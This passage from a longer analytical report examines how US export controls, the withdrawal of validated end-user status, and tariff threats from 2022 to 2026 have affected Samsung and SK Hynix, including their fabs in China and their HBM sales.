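Each β measures the change associated with one set of controls. The fixed effects remove three other influences:

- lasting differences in how much of a product each country buys
- monthly changes in a country's demand for South Korean goods in general
- monthly changes in exports of a product to all countries

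The estimate of β₂ for the October 2022 controls was −0.147, which corresponds to a 13.7 percent fall in chip exports to China. Memory exports fell by 31.9 percent. The average price per unit fell by 34.6 percent, while the quantity did not change significantly. Kim and Cho conclude that South Korean companies switched to selling China less advanced memory to avoid the controls. They found no significant effect of the 2020 or 2023 controls on total chip exports.

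This is hard to interpret because memory prices were also collapsing in 2022 and 2023. Kim and Cho do not discuss the slump, but their method removes part of its effect. If the price of a type of memory fell equally everywhere, the third fixed effect would account for it. The estimate therefore reflects how much worse exports to China did than exports of the same products to other countries.

The method can't separate the effect of the controls from a slump that was worse in China. Chinese phone makers might have cut their orders more than American data centers did, for example, or China might have bought more of the ordinary memory whose price fell most. Either difference could look like an effect of the controls, because even the narrow export categories combine cheap and expensive chips. The group of other sales available for comparison is also fairly small, since about 72 percent of South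 Korea's memory exports went to China and Hong Kong in 2022.

Matching products to the control lists is of limited help because 91 percent of memory exports to China fell into listed categories. The October 2022 rules also did not ban sales of ordinary memory to China. Exports could still plausibly have fallen, for example if Chinese customers could no longer get the processors they would have paired with Korean memory, but Kim and Cho did not test any such mechanism.

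Their study is reasonable evidence that memory exports to China did unusually badly after October 2022, but it doesn't establish that the controls caused the whole 31.9 percent fall. It also doesn't directly test Stangarone's main worry, which was about fabs in China rather than exports from South Korea. Those fabs were exempt throughout the period.

Equipment imports are closer to what worried him. KIEP's *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls and their Implications to Korea* (2023) found that China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell sharply after the controls, including in Shaanxi, Jiangsu and Liaoning, the provinces where the Korean companies have their fabs. Uncertainty about the exemption may have discouraged investment there, but memory makers also buy less equipment when memory prices fall.

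### The security case and the benefits to South Korea

The main argument for the controls is that advanced AI needs thousands of powerful processors and memory chips, which only a few countries can make. CSIS describes the rules as an attempt to use that advantage to weaken China's AI capabilities over time. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* adds that the rules target chips with potential military uses. If the controls work, the benefit may justify some lost business for allied companies.

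The case for including ordinary memory is weaker. According to Triolo, US officials probably feared that subsidised Chinese companies would eventually undercut trusted suppliers to the American government and defense industry. He thought this threat was remote because some in the industry put Yangtze Memory (YMTC) eight years behind the leaders. The fear looks more reasonable now that CXMT has won a noticeable share of the DRAM market, but CXMT grew despite the controls, which casts doubt on how well they work.

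Triolo considered the uncertainty itself a major problem for South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix could not plan normal upgrades in China and might eventually have to abandon or sell fabs worth billions of dollars. Finding a buyer would be difficult because the controls would prevent a Chinese company from running the most advanced fabs. Washington also urged South Korean companies not to replace the sales that Micron lost when China restricted its products in 2023. But memory makers sell mainly through distributors and can't easily tell which orders would have gone to Micron.

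But the controls also held back South Korea's competitors. Triolo notes that they prevented YMTC and CXMT from supplying advanced memory for the best smartphones, so Chinese device makers still needed Korean chips. Stangarone's brief discusses the controls' harm to South Korea but not this benefit. The omission is significant because he had warned in 2019 about competition from Chinese memory makers.

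The security case for export controls does not necessarily require restricting Korean-owned fabs. The historian Chris Miller told Lim that the controls were meant to stop China from acquiring technology, not to cause problems for foreign companies there. Lucy Chen of Isaiah Research, a Taiwanese firm, argued that blocking those companies would send their customers to Chinese chipmakers and leave Washington with less control and visibility. Both points support the flexibility Stangarone wanted. American and South Korean officials nevertheless later discussed how the companies could eventually leave China, according to the German Marshall Fund's *South Korea as a Case Study in US Techno-Economic Statecraft*.

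## 2024 to 2026: AI memory, factories in China and US tariffs

### The December 2024 limits on HBM sales

Stangarone's 2023 brief covered DRAM and NAND flash and did not mention high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or AI. By the end of 2024, HBM had become the Korean product that the US government most wanted to keep from China, because AI processors depend on it. On December 2, 2024, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to sell HBM to Chinese buyers.

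The rule based its limit on bandwidth density, a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. Sellers needed a licence for stacks above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. An HBM3E stack delivers about 1,200 gigabytes per second and measures roughly 11 millimeters on each side, so its density is about 10. Every type of HBM then in production exceeded the limit. The rule also applied to HBM made abroad with American technology, including stacks from South Korea. It did not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, which fell under the separate limits on processors.

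Samsung had more to lose than SK Hynix. SK Hynix sold most of its HBM to Nvidia, while Samsung struggled to qualify its newest HBM with Nvidia and sold older types to Chinese companies. Reuters reported in August 2024 that China had provided about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year, when Chinese companies were stockpiling in case of new controls.

Samsung's share of world HBM revenue was low in mid-2025, probably in part because of its difficulties with Nvidia, but the share more than doubled over the following year while the controls remained in place. Losing Chinese customers did no lasting damage to Samsung's HBM business because demand elsewhere grew so quickly. The longer-term harm may be that CXMT now has a home market for HBM where the Korean companies can't freely compete.

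### Factories in China after VEU status

In late August 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw validated end-user (VEU) status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese fabs at the end of the year. The Commerce Department planned to license what the fabs needed to keep operating, but not equipment to expand capacity or upgrade their technology, according to The Diplomat's *US Policy Shift Complicates South Korean Semiconductor Operations in China* (2025).

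The limit on upgrades was the more serious problem. Samsung was converting its Xi'an fab from NAND flash with 128 layers of memory cells to NAND with 286, and its Chinese competitor YMTC had recently begun producing 294-layer chips. Extra layers fit more storage onto the same area of silicon, so a fab that stays at 128 gradually becomes unable to compete on cost. SK Hynix had also been planning to update its DRAM fab in Wuxi.

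The companies still made a large part of their memory in China, though apparently less than when Stangarone wrote his brief:

| Product and company | Part made in China, Stangarone's 2023 brief | Part made in China, The Diplomat, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NAND flash, Samsung | 40% | 35–40% |
| NAND flash, SK Hynix | at least 30% | 20% |
| DRAM, SK Hynix | 50% | 40% |

These fabs make an estimated 12 percent of the world's DRAM and 14 percent of its NAND flash, down from an estimated 15 and 18 percent in 2022. The newer estimates come from multiplying the 2025 figures by each company's share of world sales in the third quarter of 2026.

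The administration said it was closing loopholes that put American companies at a disadvantage. The Diplomat objected that no American chipmaker still had a fab in China after SK Hynix completed its purchase of Intel's. This doesn't fully answer the administration, since Micron competes with the Korean companies worldwide, wherever they make their chips. But American policy was also contradictory. Washington let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI processors in China partly to keep Chinese companies dependent on American products, while its memory policy made it easier for Chinese manufacturers to replace Korean ones.

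Officials soon began considering annual approvals for each site instead of individual permits, according to Oxford Analytica, a consultancy. At the end of 2025, Washington approved shipments of American equipment to the fabs, and the companies have since depended on annual permission. The approval prevented an immediate crisis, but annual permission is a poor basis for planning a fab that should run for decades. AMRO adds that complying with foreign controls has forced Korean companies to set up parallel supply chains, separate engineering teams and different IT systems, which raises costs and slows product development.

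Stangarone had urged Congress in 2023 to check whether export controls were flexible enough for allied companies. His concern was justified. The first exemption lasted a year and VEU status lasted a little over two, so neither kept the companies secure for long.

### The 2025 trade deal and HBM as leverage

Stangarone's December 2025 paper, *The Impact of Trump's Tariffs on U.S.-South Korea Economic Cooperation*, describes the agreement that the two governments finalized in October. The United States would lower its general "reciprocal" tariff on Korean goods from 25 to 15 percent in return for South Korea's pledge to invest $350 billion. The pledge included money for shipbuilding and a $200 billion fund for strategic industries such as AI and energy. South Korea would pay no more than $20 billion from the fund in cash each year, so the payments could take at least ten years.

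The United States promised South Korea treatment on semiconductors "no less favorable" than it gives any partner with as much chip trade. The promise covered tariffs under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports to protect national security. Stangarone expected uncertainty to continue throughout Trump's second term.

On January 14, 2026, President Trump used Section 232 to impose a 25 percent tariff on a narrow category of AI chips but exempted imports that support the American supply chain, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. Two days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that memory makers could either build in America or pay a 100 percent tariff.

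Taiwan had meanwhile signed its own deal, under which Taiwanese chipmakers that expand in the United States may import up to two and a half times their new American capacity without extra tariffs (Teo, 2026, *When the chips are down*, The Straits Times). In return, Taiwan pledged $250 billion of investment and another $250 billion in credit guarantees. After that, it was unclear whether "no less favorable" terms meant that Seoul could claim the same tariff treatment outright or only in exchange for a similar commitment. *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows* (Stan, 2026) describes the promise as parity rather than exemption.

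Stangarone told Teo that the threat was a way to get more investment and that tariffs would raise costs for American manufacturers. He advised South Korea to "hold firm to its position" and expect Washington to honor the agreement. He argued that HBM gave South Korea leverage because AI developers needed it and SK Hynix had already sold its entire output for the year. Kim Yang-hee, an economist at Daegu University, similarly suggested that Korean chipmakers use their long-term contracts with American technology companies to press for stable tariffs.

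The trade figures partly support this. Only $13.8 billion of South Korea's chip exports, or 8 percent, went to the United States in 2025. A 25 percent tariff on that amount would be about $3.5 billion, and American buyers short of memory would probably bear much of it. SK Hynix alone made many times that in operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. But AMRO warns that tariffs could do more harm if they also covered electronics containing Korean chips, many of which reach the United States through factories elsewhere in Asia.

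HBM is also less useful as leverage when Washington can threaten other Korean industries. A memory shortage gives American companies a reason to oppose tariffs on memory, but not tariffs on Korean cars.

### The November 2026 tariff proposal

In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's reciprocal tariffs, according to Brookings' *Navigating uncertainty in US-ROK economic ties*. Those tariffs were based on an emergency powers law, so the ruling did not remove tariffs imposed under Section 232 or prevent the administration from using other trade laws. In September, Lutnick promised a "targeted" chip tariff that would spare companies producing in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Seoul confirmed that month that chip investment was part of its talks with Washington.

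In a report published in late November, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) accused South Korea of using government support to build too much capacity in semiconductors, cars and petrochemicals. It proposed a 15 percent tariff on Korean goods, in line with the 2025 deal, and warned that the rate could rise to 25 percent if talks failed. The report's main example was a planned chip cluster in southwestern Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won, or about $300 billion, according to Faisal (2026), in *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout*.

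President Lee Jae Myung replied on November 29 that the world had too few chips, not too many, and that prices were soaring. He was right about current conditions, but the USTR was concerned about what might happen once the new fabs opened, and memory shortages have often ended in gluts. Its evidence of concentration doesn't show excess capacity, however, because companies can have large market shares while the whole industry is short of supply. Lee Min-hyung (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that, according to the USTR's notice, two Korean companies have more than 70 percent of the DRAM market and 51 percent of NAND flash sales. Market estimates for the third quarter of 2026 are slightly lower, at 67 and 47 percent.

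The proposal relies on Section 301, which covers foreign practices that burden American commerce. The 2025 promise on chips, as Stangarone describes it, applies to Section 232. South Korea therefore can't be sure that the promise would protect it from the proposed duties, although the USTR said they would be subject to existing trade commitments. In early December, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry, on companies that did not build in the United States.

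### SK Hynix's cancelled New York plants

Washington's export controls were already making it harder to build the US factories it demanded. Solidigm, the SK Hynix subsidiary that grew out of Intel's NAND business, had planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND flash plants in Marcy, New York. SK Hynix wanted to help pay for them with revenue from an expanded fab in Dalian, China, but it struggled to get licences for the American equipment that fab needed, and Solidigm has scrapped the New York project, according to Lee Min-hyung.

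This is the clearest evidence so far for Stangarone's 2023 warning that American policy might discourage the investment it was meant to attract. Washington's refusal to allow expansion in China lost the US a project more than ten times as large as SK Hynix's $4 billion HBM packaging plant in Indiana. But the licences may not be the only reason for the loss. SK Hynix had paused Solidigm's planned stock market listing in October, citing market volatility, and spending $45 billion on NAND flash plants is risky even in a good year.

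SK Hynix is still going ahead with its Indiana plant. It broke ground in August 2026 and plans to begin mass production in the second half of 2029, after Trump's term ends. The plant will package HBM, so it will not replace the NAND production that New York would have gained.

### Export markets and Chinese competitors

South Korea now sells a smaller share of its chips to China. AMRO found that China and Hong Kong took about 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports over roughly a decade. Their share of memory exports was even higher in 2022. By 2024 they took a little over half of all chip exports, while Taiwan's share had risen from about 6 percent in 2020 to more than 14 percent, according to South Korean trade statistics.

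Taiwan's rise is due in large part to HBM. SK Hynix ships stacks there for TSMC to package with Nvidia's processors, many of which then go to American data centers. Customs figures therefore understate South Korea's dependence on American demand. Direct chip exports to the United States grew by 30 percent in 2025, but CSIS reports that total chip exports also grew, by 22 percent to $173.4 billion. The American share rose only from about 7.5 to 8 percent.

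Chinese manufacturers are catching up, though unevenly. In September 2025, The Diplomat reported a forecast that CXMT would match Micron's DRAM production within a year. In the third quarter of 2026, CXMT's share of DRAM revenue was still less than half of Micron's. Revenue is an imperfect measure of production because CXMT concentrates on cheaper memory, but the gap is large. *What China's HBM Catch-Up Should Teach Korea* (Castro and Kim, 2026) cites Korean and industry reports suggesting that CXMT is moving faster in HBM than many in Seoul expected, but still puts South Korea ahead.

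In a July 2026 column, *Maximizing South Korea's AI Momentum*, Stangarone argued that the exceptional profits of Samsung and SK Hynix would not last. By one estimate he cited, the price of memory for consumer electronics had risen roughly 660 percent in a year, and Apple had asked the Trump administration for permission to buy Chinese memory. He argued that even if Apple did not buy it, other companies would turn to CXMT and YMTC, which both planned to expand in 2027.

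He also doubted that data center construction would continue at its current pace, citing local opposition, shortages of equipment and power, and the lack of a "compelling, profitable use case" for AI. The last reason is the weakest, because he named coding and research as clear uses in the same column, and AI companies can keep buying memory before they make a profit if investors are willing to fund them.

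Stangarone compared Samsung and SK Hynix to Cisco and Oracle, which supplied the early internet but later lost their central place to companies such as Amazon and Google. He wrote that South Korea should use the money from the boom to develop new industries, above all "physical AI", meaning robots, autonomous systems and automated factories, and that it should help startups find uses for AI that nobody has thought of yet. This plan for diversification is more specific than the one he offered in 2019.

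Stangarone nevertheless wanted South Korea to keep building memory fabs. He thought that leaving basic memory to China and moving into more advanced products, which would be the usual advice, was a security risk when governments use trade as a weapon. But he also expected prices to fall, and fabs begun near the top of a boom may open during the slump that follows, when their output could make it worse. He accepted that risk to protect market share but didn't estimate the cost. The expansion he favored is also close to what the USTR objected to four months later.

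### Rival strategies for South Korea

Stangarone's recommendations still depend on closer cooperation with the United States. In 2023, he wanted investment in both countries and more flexible export controls. In October 2026, he argued in *The U.S. and Korea Should Be Bold in Their Investments* that part of South Korea's investment money should go to projects that improve national and supply chain security, even at some commercial risk. Private companies may not build a second source of an essential product if the existing one is cheaper, so governments have a reason to help. In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (2026), James Jungbok Lee also sees the two countries' interests as linked.

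The problem is that South Korea provides the $350 billion and carries the risk, while much of the added security goes to the United States. The New York case also shows that joint investment and flexible controls can depend on each other. South Korea can offer only the investment, because the United States decides how flexible the controls are.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, recommends in *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025) that South Korea move further from China by restricting advanced exports and depending less on the Chinese market. In return, South Korea would seek a "chips-for-trade" arrangement that guaranteed its chip exports and limited American tariffs on its other important goods. The restrictions would slow Chinese competitors, and access to allied markets would gradually make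 up for lost sales. The current shortage strengthens this case, because a company with more orders than it can fill loses little by turning away Chinese customers.

That would change in a slump, when the Chinese market would be harder to replace. ITIF's plan also depends on Washington keeping its commitments. South Korea secured tariff terms in October 2025, faced the threat of a 100 percent chip tariff three months later, and was threatened with a 25 percent tariff on its goods generally by the following November. South Korea would have less to bargain with if it had already given up its Chinese business.

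Others want to keep working with China, within limits. *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic clarity* (Nam, 2026) reports that experts at a Korea Times roundtable in November 2026 recommended cooperating with both powers while setting clear boundaries around critical technologies. Kim Sung-han, a participant, called for consulting Washington about cooperation with China. The economic case for continuing to sell memory chips in China is that any customers Samsung and SK Hynix give up there would go to CXMT and YMTC, which could use the revenue to develop better chips.

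But staying in China may only delay the loss of market share. The Diplomat acknowledged that the Korean companies would have lost some share to Chinese subsidies and pressure to buy domestic chips even if Washington had allowed upgrades. Both governments can also threaten the companies' fabs there. Keeping the existing plants running makes sense while they earn money and Washington permits it, but large new investments are hard to justify when the US government reconsiders its permission every year.
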